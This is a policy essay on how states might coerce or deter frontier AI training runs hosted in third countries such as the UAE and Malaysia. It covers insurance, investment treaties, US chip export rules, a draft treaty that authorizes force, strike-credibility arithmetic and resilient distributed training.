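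Data centers are also hard to insure for reasons unrelated to the war, so a developer that struggles to insure a campus in Abu Dhabi might struggle in Texas too. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) lists skeptical insurers among the industry's general troubles, along with hardware shortages and angry neighbors. The broker Howden found that exposure to natural disasters, war and liability was clustering around data centers in ways that individual insurance programs don't account for, according to *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026).

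### What insurance pays for

Having a policy does not guarantee payment, because what an insurer owes can depend on whether an incident counts as war, terrorism or hostile action. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais, after which this was disputed. If a state used unmarked drones or quietly damaged a cooling system, the owner could spend years arguing with its insurer about what had happened.

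Pinsent Masons adds that many businesses lose more from being unable to operate than from physical damage. Policies usually pay for lost income only when damage to the property caused it. Some also cover closures ordered by the authorities, but an owner that shuts down voluntarily because of a threat would generally bear the loss itself.

Insurance against a strike makes an owner a little less willing to comply with a threat. The insurer pays for a building destroyed by a missile, but nobody compensates the owner for chips left idle by stopping a training run to save the building. The effect is limited in the Gulf because few owners can insure the full value of a large site, and those that can would still worry about their staff.

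### Lenders

A shortage of insurance can make it harder to borrow money. Most lenders want insurance on whatever secures the loan, since a destroyed building is worthless as collateral. Middle East Insurance Review reports that lenders to data centers demand cover for the full cost of construction, even when the largest plausible loss is much smaller. Insurers can supply only a fraction of that cover at competitive rates through traditional construction policies. This shortage affects very large sites in general, and war cover is scarcer still.

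The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) writes that lenders generally make continuous war cover a condition of financing, though it seems to be referring to movable assets such as ships and aircraft. If lenders applied the same rule to a data center, a canceled policy could put the borrower in default even if the building was undamaged. No public loan agreement shows whether lenders to Gulf data centers have done this. The closest evidence is MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage*, which predicts that lenders will give more weight to political violence when they evaluate oil and gas projects.

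Governments can fill part of the gap. During the war, the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency, announced a $20 billion insurance facility for shipping. Its ordinary political risk insurance covers political violence against investments in emerging markets. No comparable facility for data centers seems to exist, but a host state with a large sovereign fund could guarantee the loans or lend the money directly.

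### What the host may owe a foreign investor

If insurance does not cover the loss, a foreign owner may be able to claim against the host state. Many pairs of countries have investment treaties that let an investor from one take the other to international arbitration. Hickey and colleagues explain that such treaties typically promise "full protection and security", which requires the host to use due diligence to protect the investment from harm.

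The leading case on this promise during armed conflict is *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd. (AAPL) v. Sri Lanka*, decided in 1990. AAPL, a Hong Kong company, owned about 48 percent of a Sri Lankan company that ran a shrimp farm. In January 1987, government forces launched an operation against Tamil rebels in the area. The farm was destroyed and about 20 of its employees were killed. AAPL claimed about $8 million under Britain's investment treaty with Sri Lanka, which also covered Hong Kong.

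AAPL argued that the treaty made Sri Lanka liable for the loss whoever was at fault. The tribunal disagreed and held that a host has to take reasonable care but does not guarantee an investment's safety. It also could not establish whether soldiers or rebels had destroyed the farm. Sri Lanka still lost, because the farm's management had offered to cooperate with the authorities and the majority thought the government should have tried to remove suspected rebels from the staff peacefully before it sent in armed forces. AAPL received only $460,000 plus interest, partly because the tribunal would not count the future profits of a business that had barely started exporting.

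Since the tribunal did not know who had destroyed the farm, its reasoning should also apply when the attacker is another state. A claim would then depend on whether the host took reasonable precautions with the means it had. A claim against the UAE over the March 2026 attacks looks weak, because the country was intercepting most of a very large bombardment and no specific warning about Amazon's buildings is publicly known. A claim would be stronger if a host ignored a credible warning about a particular site or refused to let the owner protect it.

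A threat against a training run would put the host in a more awkward position. Suppose China threatens the Abu Dhabi campus because of one developer's run, the UAE does nothing, and China destroys the site. A foreign investor in the building could argue, much as AAPL did, that the government had a peaceful way to prevent the attack and should have used it. But if the UAE evicts the developer, the developer may bring a claim for its lost investment. Hickey and colleagues note that many treaties have exceptions for essential security interests. These would probably help the UAE more against the developer's claim, because they are written for measures a state takes and fit a failure to act less well.

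Treaties can also help shareholders, who usually cannot rely on their own government to claim for damage to a foreign company. AAPL, for example, was a minority shareholder in a local firm. But a treaty must cover the investment. The United States has one with Bahrain and does not appear to have one with the UAE, so Amazon may have rights in Bahrain that it lacks in the UAE, unless it invested there through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the UAE. AAPL's award was small because the firm had no history of profits, and an award for a new data center could be small for the same reason.

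### Can a threat work through the cost of capital?

The Middle East Institute, an American think tank, argues that Iran designed its attacks to make global investors nervous about the Gulf's AI projects. The war had that effect on insurers, at least.

Share prices are less helpful. In February, before the war, Amazon's shares fell 11 percent in after-hours trading when it announced about $200 billion of spending for the year, according to Fortune (2026). At the end of April, with two cloud regions badly damaged, they fell nearly 2 percent after the company's quarterly results and then rose about 3 percent. In those results, Amazon (2026) reported that AWS had grown 28 percent, its fastest rate in 15 quarters. Investors evidently cared much more about Amazon's spending and growth than about drone attacks.

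Amazon is worth more than $2 trillion, so losing all of a $6 billion site would cost it less than 0.3 percent of its value, far too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements in its share price. Share prices therefore cannot show whether a threat makes a particular data center harder to finance. The interest rates on loans to individual Gulf projects would be a much better test, but nobody seems to have published them.

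Whether a project goes ahead despite the threat depends heavily on who funds it. Brookfield's partner in Qatar is a sovereign fund, and CSIS takes the deal as a sign that such long-term investors are not retreating. Gulf governments want data centers in order to depend less on oil and to tie themselves to Washington, so they may accept returns that a bank would not. They can also go without insurance and absorb the loss. Amazon can do much the same with its own money. Smaller operators such as Aolani, ByteDance's partner in Malaysia, lack those reserves, and losing a lender could end their projects.

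Lenders also react to non-military threats. Financing deals in Malaysia stalled before the new American chip rules, which is probably the clearest evidence that uncertainty alone can delay construction. But that threat was to the chip supply, and the US government could carry it out easily and without killing anyone.

Raising the cost of capital comes too late to stop a dangerous training run in a data center that is already built and paid for. A lender can refuse to finance the next data center, but the existing one may operate for many months before its insurance comes up for renewal, which could be long enough to finish a frontier run.

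The pressure is also the same whatever the developer does, because insurers set their prices mainly by location. In Abu Dhabi, a developer that gave up automated AI research would pay the same premium as one that continued it, and so would the bank in the next building. Insurers could offer a discount for avoiding dangerous research, but only if they knew what the chips were computing. Without such a discount, a developer's cheapest response to a higher premium is to build elsewhere and train the same model there.

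## Could chip controls or a treaty do the work of the threat?

Higher insurance premiums and nervous lenders put pressure on every tenant in a place at once. A government that controls the supply of AI chips can put pressure on a narrower target without killing anyone. Having this alternative makes its military threats less believable, because a state considering a strike compares it with the next best option.

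Suppose that a finished training run would do the threatening state harm L, and that a strike would bring harm K through retaliation, damaged alliances and dead bystanders. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of stopping the run and the state has no other option, the strike is worthwhile when 0.9 × L > K. Now suppose the state could also impose an export ban that would do it almost no harm and has a 60 percent chance of working. The strike then adds only 30 percentage points to the chance of stopping the run, so it is worthwhile when 0.3 × L > K, and the smallest L that justifies it is three times as large as before.

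This reasoning assumes that both options work in time. If the state tries the ban first and it fails, the strike becomes as attractive as it was before. A ban on new chips has almost no chance of ending a training run within a week, because the run already has its chips. Chip controls can therefore replace a military threat fairly well for deterring work on a cluster that does not exist yet, but poorly for compelling someone to stop a run already under way.

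### What a host will accept for chips

Without threatening force, Washington got the UAE to accept limits on G42's Chinese investments and on its customers, and to allow US monitoring of its clusters, in return for American chips.

These conditions determine who may use the computing, but none is known to limit the capability of the models an American tenant may train. They show that a host will restrict its customers in return for chips, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop a training run that both it and Washington wanted.

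Washington has less leverage once the chips are installed, but a permission that expires, like G42's, preserves some of it because the company has to keep qualifying for it.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

Before November 2026, American export controls had a large gap. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, reminded exporters that chips for a company headquartered in China need a license, but the same company could rent those chips in Malaysia. BIS had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover the sale of computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

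BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes this gap. The new rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

| Situation | Is a license needed? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone ships advanced chips to a data center, knowing it will supply a "significant volume" of computing to such a company | Yes, wherever the data center is |
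| A data center starts supplying such a company after the chips have arrived | Yes; the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get it |
| A data center was already supplying such a company before the rule | Yes, within 90 days |
| The computing runs a commercial recommender system, as in online shops and social media | No |
| Someone ships advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment |

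BIS decides applications to supply Chinese companies case by case, so it can approve some as a reward or a concession.

The rule also restores an older license requirement for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Bahrain was among the countries in those groups when Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) listed them.

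The license requirement applies to the companies that ship the chips and run the data centers, but BIS also warns host states that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under American export law. This is close to triadic coercion, with trade penalties instead of force. It seems to be working on Malaysia so far, since the country's trade minister endorsed compliance two days after BIS filed the rule.

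### The gaps

Morrison Foerster put the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company can rent about 760 of them at one site without anyone needing a license. The 36,000 newer chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia total about 100 times the threshold.

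A cluster just under the threshold is far too small for frontier training, but it could still exceed the training limit in a draft international agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, which 760 H100s can perform in about six weeks at 40 percent of their top speed.

A company might also rent from many sites and stay below the threshold at each. BIS adds sites together only if they are linked, meaning that they share resources and balance their workloads as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers. Splitting up the machines would hamper a large training run much more than it would a fleet of AI researchers, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

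The exemption for recommender systems could be harder to police. ByteDance needs a lot of computing to choose videos for TikTok users, and the same chips can train a language model. An operator that cannot see what its customer is computing has to rely on what the customer tells it. The rule does require operators to investigate who owns and controls their customers, which should make it harder for a customer to conceal its owner by using a shell company.

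Time is the most serious limitation for anyone who wants to stop a particular run. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to comply, and a run that was well under way in November may finish before then. Under the rule, a data center that ignores the deadline may "face future export restrictions". That is a strong penalty for an operator that wants to expand, but an operator that already has all the chips it needs for one very valuable run might accept it.

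### Delay for Chinese developers

Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, releases a major model about every six months. That interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters in November, but one of the sources said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

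The same source also blamed part of Z.AI's delay on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The sources are anonymous, and Chinese developers and their suppliers may have reasons to exaggerate the rule's damage while BIS is still accepting comments on it. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad but said it was still assessing the consequences, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

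If the Moonshot estimate is right, the rule could delay each of one developer's models by six months. Delaney counted MAIM as a success if it caused a delay of six months or more, though he meant a delay to AI progress in general. A strike on a single rented cluster might cause no longer a delay than the rule would if the developer could find another cluster.

The rule is also expensive for the companies that rent out the machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule. The Business Times cites an index showing that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and November 24, to $7.19 an hour. It also reports that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Renting to new customers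 at a lower price is still much better for these owners than having a data center destroyed in an attack.

But the rule may move the most worrying work, training, to China, where Washington has less influence. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run the finished ones abroad. It also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite the controls. At the Abilene ratio of power to chips, that would be roughly 700,000 chips, enough for several frontier training runs if a few developers had them in large clusters. If training moves to China, the United States could not later work through a Malaysian operator or government, and would have to threaten a nuclear power over a building on its own soil.

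### What could China do about the Gulf?

China has no comparable control over the chips in Abu Dhabi. Its main economic ties to the Gulf are in other industries, and using them against one data center would be clumsy.

Oil is the largest of these ties. China imports more crude oil than any other country and buys much of it from the Gulf. It could threaten to buy less from the UAE unless a training run stopped, but replacing that oil would be difficult while fighting in the region was already disrupting supplies. The UAE could sell to other buyers. A partial boycott would hurt both countries but not the developer.

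Construction supplies are more relevant, because China dominates the manufacture of solar panels and batteries. In January 2025 the Emirati energy company Masdar named Chinese companies as preferred suppliers of both for a solar plant in Abu Dhabi meant to deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock. Beijing could delay the later stages of the AI campus by withholding such equipment. However, the UAE also has gas and nuclear power, and panels already installed would keep working.

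China can also offer or withdraw investment and trade. But G42 has already chosen American chips over its Chinese holdings once. That suggests Beijing has less influence than Washington over the UAE's decisions on computing, though one company's choice does not settle how the country would choose if much more trade were at stake.

China can pressure Washington directly by restricting exports of rare earths, its strongest economic leverage. It refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets, electronics and weapons. After China restricted exports of some of them in April 2025, the two governments negotiated, and that summer the United States lifted new restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. That October, Beijing announced wider controls, similar to American chip rules, that would have required foreign companies to get Chinese permission to export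 some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Beijing suspended these controls for a year after further talks.

Both the United States and China have peaceful means of pressure, but Washington can aim a narrow measure at the host of a Chinese training run, while Beijing's best measure is a broad one against the United States itself. China used rare earths to win concessions on software. They probably would not persuade Washington to stop a training run it thought might decide the balance of power, and using them that way would invite retaliation against the whole Chinese economy.

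This gives China somewhat more reason than the United States to consider a military threat against a data center in a third country. But a lack of good alternatives does not make a strike less dangerous. A strike on Abu Dhabi could kill Americans and draw in the American forces stationed there, so L would still have to be very large. Beijing could also try covert sabotage first, which needs no cooperation from the host and carries less risk of war than a missile strike.

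The asymmetry could shrink, too. If Chinese companies learn to make competitive chips in large numbers, Malaysia could host their training runs without Nvidia. American chip controls would then be much less effective, and Washington's position in Malaysia would be more like Beijing's in the Gulf.

### Agreements that authorize force

In TIME in 2023, Yudkowsky proposed force as part of an international moratorium. He wanted a cap on the computing power that anyone, including governments and their armies, could use to train a model, and a system to track every AI chip sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the members would launch an airstrike against it. He thought they should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium.

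The institute he co-founded has since described what such an arrangement might look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. Abecassis, one of the paper's four authors, is also a critic of MAIM.

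The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility, so the rule would cover a small company's server room as well as Stargate UAE. The authors think the halt might have to last for decades.

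States that stay outside the coalition would first face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined, and could impose sanctions and visa bans if they did not. If a state or a rogue developer kept working toward superintelligence, members could turn to other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording is broad enough to cover sabotage or an airstrike. The proposal compares such action with past interventions to stop violations of arms control agreements.

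Companies have no separate status in this scheme. A developer in a member country would have to obey that country's law, and one that moved to a nonmember would depend on a country the coalition was trying to cut off from chips.

The agreement would change the two hypothetical threats considerably. Suppose an American developer moved a banned run to Abu Dhabi and the UAE had not joined. The coalition would address its demand to the Emirati government, but Washington would now support the demand and could order its own company to stop. The UAE would no longer have to defy the United States to satisfy China. It would also know the limit and that it applied to both great powers, so giving in would look less like submission to a rival. The UAE could keep its data centers for permitted work by joining and admitting inspectors.

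But if the UAE refused the combined demands of Washington and Beijing, it would have no other superpower to turn to, unlike Kuwait in the 1980s.

The agreement would not by itself make it legal for the United States and China to strike a state that had not joined. A treaty binds only its members, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The two countries would still need the Security Council's authorization. That would be much easier to imagine with both of them in favor, though Russia, Britain and France could each veto it. Members could consent in advance to inspections or even sabotage on their own soil, which would give enforcement against them a stronger legal basis.

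Such a coalition would rarely need to launch a strike, because a nonmember would have great difficulty building a large cluster without the coalition's chips or equipment. The remaining danger would come from chips already in place and from better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a job that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 400, which would fit in an ordinary building. An air force could easily destroy the building but might never find it. This is one reason the draft also restricts AI research.

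### Who would sign it, and who would enforce it?

The authors admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and they list giving up the American lead in AI among the drawbacks. Policy has hardly moved toward their position since. The November 2026 rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

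Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma argument that leads people to expect no agreement. According to that argument, each country would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but would do better by racing whatever the other side does. They reject it partly because racing increases the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including the winner. They also argue that a country can influence whether its rival races. But an agreement would have to persuade governments that still accept the argument, and those governments would need proof that the other side was complying. Scher and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they would give inspectors physical access to the machines. A government that uses the same data centers for secret work might refuse that access.

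Even a signed agreement would be hard to enforce against its strongest members. The draft lets existing chips remain in use, so a country that withdrew might need little time to start a large training run. If China did so, an American airstrike would risk nuclear war whether or not a treaty authorized it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspect a covert project may consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The authorization to use force would be most credible against weaker states that host computing owned by others, such as the UAE and Malaysia, but the coalition would also have the most alternatives to force there.

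## Does spread ownership make the threat unbelievable?

Attacking a country that hosts other people's computing, such as the UAE or Malaysia, is less dangerous than attacking China or the United States. But a missile that hits a data center there can anger the host, the owners' home states and any ally that has promised to help. A threat against the site is believable only if a strike would achieve enough to justify making these enemies.

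### When a strike is worth its cost

A target should believe a threat if the threatening state would be better off carrying it out than leaving the project alone. That is the case when

s × L > K

As in the comparison with export bans, L is the harm the threatening state expects from the finished project, and K is what it would lose by striking. The chance that the strike stops the project is s. A strike that wrecks the building has not stopped the project if the developer resumes the training run in another country a week later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else, and a government that shares their doubts will set L lower.

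An estimate of K starts with the chance that each party hits back, multiplied by the harm it would do, and summed across all parties. It also includes the harm from lost goodwill, such as reduced trade and allies who stop cooperating, which the strike causes even if nobody retaliates.

The textbook rule for deterrence includes p, the probability that the threatening state carries out its threat. One way to estimate p is to compare s × L with K. The target has to guess how the threatening state sees s, L and K, and may guess wrong. Wildeford and Delaney worry that the United States might mistake a serious Chinese threat for a bluff.

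### An example with invented numbers

Suppose stopping the project is worth 100 to the threatening state. The numbers in this example are invented, so only the comparisons between them matter.

| Where the project runs | s | s × L | K | Believable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One campus in a nuclear rival's homeland | 0.8 | 80 | 90 | No |
| The same campus in an unprotected host state | 0.8 | 80 | 30 | Yes |
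| The same campus in a host state with a great power's guarantee | 0.8 | 80 | 75 | Barely |
| Three campuses in three unprotected host states | 0.5 | 50 | 90 | No |

Attacking the rival's homeland would bring the attacker the most harm because the rival would probably retaliate. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, expect that being on home soil will protect American and Chinese data centers from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". In the third row, there is an even chance that the guarantor honors its guarantee and the attacker loses 90, so the guarantee adds an expected loss of 45 to the original 30. In the fourth row, the attacker has to destroy all three campuses. If each strike has a 0.8 chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 0.5, and the attacker loses 30 three times.

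A slightly stronger guarantee would make the threat unbelievable. If the chance that the protector honors it rises from 50 to 60 percent, K becomes 84 and the threat is no longer believable. Air defenses that lower s to 0.7 have the same effect, since a strike is then worth 70 and K is 75. In the rival's homeland, slightly more fear would make the threat believable. If the threatening state puts L at 115, a strike there is worth 92 and K is 90. For the three unprotected hosts, L would have to exceed 180 for the threat to be believable.

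The second row assumes that the developer depends on the campus. If the developer has a comparable cluster at home and can restart there, s might be only 0.2. The strike would then be worth 20 but cost 30, so the threat would fail even though the host has no protector. This is probably the most realistic change to the example, because the leading American developers have most of their computing in the United States.

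The result for three campuses depends on how many of them the run needs. If it needs all three, the attacker can choose the easiest one, and the figures are the same as in the second row, 80 against 30. If the run can survive the loss of one campus but not two, the attacker has to destroy two. The chance of success is then 0.64 and the cost is 60, so the threat is barely believable.

It also matters whether the campuses are in different countries. Striking three campuses in one unprotected country would offend one host government instead of three, so K might stay near 30 and the threat would be believable, at about 51 against 30. With more sites in that country, s eventually becomes too small. If the UAE divided its computing among eight sites and a run could continue on any one of them, the chance of destroying all eight would be 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, which is too low even if K is 30.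 The arithmetic treats each strike as independent, which favors the defender, because an attacker whose missiles get past the air defenses at one site can probably do it at the next.

None of these changes involves ownership. Suppose the campus in the unprotected host has investors from several countries, and each investor's home state has a one-in-four chance of imposing sanctions that would cost the attacker 40. Each home state then adds 10 to K. Two home states would raise K from 30 to 50, but more than five would be needed to make the threat unbelievable. A single nuclear power with an even chance of fighting for its company would add 45, compared with 40 from four of these home states combined.

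Moving a campus abroad can make a threat more believable, because the attacker has less to fear from the host than from a nuclear rival. A strike would also harm any foreign owners, which makes it riskier for the attacker if their governments are willing to act. Dividing a training run among several sites makes a strike less likely to succeed. An owner who wants protection will usually gain more from a firm security guarantee or a second site than from another foreign shareholder.

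The threatening state can also change the calculation by committing itself publicly. If backing down would then damage its reputation by R, it will strike when s × L + R > K. An R of just over 10 is enough to make the threat against the rival's homeland believable. Publicity also makes it harder for the rival to give in without embarrassment, so a more believable threat does not necessarily get more compliance.

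### Can foreign stakes work as a tripwire?

People who expect foreign owners to protect a data center rely on an old argument about soldiers. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling asked what the 7,000 or so American troops in West Berlin could do if the Soviet Union attacked. He answered, "Bluntly, they can die", and in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop there. Such a force, known as a tripwire, is too small to win, but an attack on it is supposed to draw its government into the war.

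American companies bring American engineers, equipment and money to a site in Abu Dhabi, and an attacker might fear that harming them would lead the United States to intervene. The engineers most resemble Schelling's garrison, the troops in Berlin who could not leave without abandoning the city. But a data center needs few people on site, and they can leave. A threat that gives a developer a week to end a training run also gives everyone a week to get out. When Iran threatened companies, it told their employees to evacuate. Once the employees have gone, the attacker is threatening only property, and governments have usually been less willing to go to war over property than over dead citizens.

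Even soldiers may not be a reliable tripwire. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued that small deployments often fail to deter because they do not stop an attacker from winning quickly, and the soldiers' deaths do not oblige their government to start a larger war. If that is true of a few thousand troops, a data center is unlikely to get much protection from its owner's nationality.

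Research on investment and war gives the owner somewhat more hope. In *Investing in the Peace* (2001), Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer found that countries with closer financial ties had fewer military disputes. They argued that these ties let governments show resolve without fighting. When a leader keeps making threats while investors pull out, the other side can see that the threats are serious and offer a compromise. They thought the money both sides would lose in a war was too simple an explanation, because a government that knows its rival is afraid of losing money can demand more from it.

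On this account, foreign stakes should make threats against data centers rarer, but more believable when a state makes them. Suppose Beijing threatened the Abu Dhabi campus and kept up the threat while Gulf funds sold their Chinese investments. The Emiratis would have better reason to take it seriously than if China had nothing to lose.

Margit Bussmann found in 2010 that foreign direct investment, which includes factories and data centers, also lowers the risk of deadly disputes. She found that conflict drives investors away too, so the pattern partly reflects companies choosing peaceful places. These studies compare countries over many years. They give some reason to expect fewer wars between countries that invest in each other, but they are weak evidence that an attacker would spare a particular building because of who owns it.

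Both American and Chinese companies have invested in data centers in Johor, Malaysia. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, but they think that in a wider regional conflict Beijing might use diplomatic pressure or other coercion to keep American companies from using their data centers there. If they are right, mixed investment gives Johor's data centers some protection against missiles, but much less against a demand that Malaysia cut off one side's machines.

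### Attackers with little left to lose

This argument assumes an attacker that wants to keep its trade and avoid a larger war. Iran was already at war with the United States when it struck Amazon's data centers, so it had little more to lose by angering Amazon's home state. In the invented example, K for such a state might be 5, and a strike with a one-in-ten chance of achieving something worth 100 would still be worthwhile.

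Foreign ownership can even attract an attacker that wants to hurt the owners' governments. Iran threatened companies because they had American shareholders. The more enemy companies there are in a building, the more such an attacker gains by striking it. An investor from a neutral country might deter the attacker slightly, because a strike would give that country a grievance too.

A state at peace could reach a similar position if it believed that a rival's model would soon leave it powerless. It would still have cities and trade to lose in a war, but it would expect to lose control of them anyway once the rival finished the model. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this expectation would be enough to make China risk war. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, since domination might never come. American retaliation is less likely if the site is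 in a third country, so a threat against that site becomes believable at a lower level of desperation than a threat against one in Texas.

### Owners whose states will not fight

A foreign owner adds to K only if its home state would respond to the attack, and two recent cases give reason to doubt that it would. In August 2025 Russian missiles hit an electronics factory in western Ukraine owned by Flex, a company headquartered in Texas, and injured more than a dozen people. President Trump said he was unhappy about it, but the United States did not retaliate. Washington also did not publicly treat the damage to Amazon's Gulf sites as an attack on the United States.

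Even a government that owns the property may hesitate to use force over it. The British government held a majority of shares in the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company when Iran nationalized it in 1951. Britain had plans to seize the refinery at Abadan by force but dropped them, largely because the United States would not support an invasion. Two years later, Britain and the United States helped overthrow Iran's prime minister. The comparison is loose because Iran took the property without bombing it, but it suggests that an attacker could face a delayed or covert response even if there is no open military one.

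Many owners come from countries that could not retaliate militarily against China or the United States. If an American missile destroyed chips belonging to a Southeast Asian cloud company, the company's government could protest, restrict American companies or move closer to China. Those responses are part of K, and together they could do the United States substantial harm, but much less than a Chinese attack on American forces would.

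Having many owners could weaken deterrence against an attack if each expects another to respond. A Japanese investor might look to Washington, and Washington might say the damage is mainly the host's concern. The attacker would then face many complaints but perhaps no organized retaliation. One government that has clearly promised to respond would deter an attacker more, even if its companies owned only a small share of the site.

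### When the threatening state is also an investor

Sometimes a strike would hurt the threatening state's own investors or partners. ByteDance said in 2023 that global investors, including American firms such as General Atlantic, owned about 60 percent of it. An American strike on a cluster that ByteDance rents in Malaysia would therefore slightly hurt American investors. In 2024, a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.AI. If China destroyed a data center in Saudi Arabia, it would attack a partner of its own AI industry.

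The financial loss alone is unlikely to stop a government that thinks its survival is at stake. Even a site worth several billion dollars is a small loss for the United States or China. Investors could still influence the decision through lobbyists, and they have reasons to argue that the intelligence about the training run is wrong. They may also know more than the government about who rents the machines. This knowledge could prevent a mistaken strike, or it could raise s by helping the threatening state find the right building.

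A state whose companies are inside the project has less need for a missile strike, since it can order them to stop supplying the site, as the United States could in Abu Dhabi. It could also order its own citizens and companies to leave before a strike, which would reduce its losses and show resolve in the way Gartzke and his colleagues describe. But that order would also warn the developer, which could use the time to copy its model and move the training run. A state that wants the target to comply may want to give that warning, while one that expects to attack would rather the developer stayed where it is.

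### Training one model at several sites

The argument about spread sites depends on whether one training run can use machines hundreds of kilometers apart and continue after losing some of them. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips process different shares of the data and combine their results before starting the next step. They repeat this millions of times, and a slow connection between two groups delays all of them each time.

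A company can shorten the wait with its own fiber-optic cables. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes linking two of the company's largest AI data centers in late 2025 so that they could work on the same job. The sites are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network. It spread the work because it needed land and electricity.

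The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone has the computing power of 769,000 H100 chips and cost $24.1 billion. QTS built it, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably trains models there. The involvement of several companies doesn't make the site less risky to attack, because everything is in the United States.

Linking sites in this way does not necessarily make a run harder to interrupt. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains that a delay in any part of the process leaves the other chips idle. Destroying either site would therefore stop a job that uses both until engineers restarted it from a saved copy on the remaining chips. An attacker might also cut the cables between the sites. That would probably kill nobody, but crews can repair a cable on land much faster than anyone can rebuild a data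 center.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) considers a hypothetical 10-gigawatt decentralized training run, ten times the planned size of Stargate UAE, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States and connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The sites would process each batch of data in about 5 seconds, then take a quarter of a second to combine their results. Even if training paused each time they did this, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

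The connections would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. No one has trained a model on that scale. The largest long-distance precedent in the analysis is a May 2025 test by Nvidia, in which two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart trained a model with 340 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.

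Google has since developed a method that needs much less communication and lets training continue when a site fails. The method, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner trains its own full copy of the model on its own share of the data. At intervals it sends pieces of its copy to a central program, the synchronizer, which merges them with pieces from other learners and sends back the result. Learners don't have to wait for one another. If a learner drops out, the synchronizer merges what it receives from the rest, and if the learner returns, it gets an up-to-date copy.

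*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reports a real-world test of this method on a model with 12 billion parameters. The chips were in four regions of the United States, linked at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization. In other tests, the engineers deliberately caused failures, and training continued even after whole learners dropped out.

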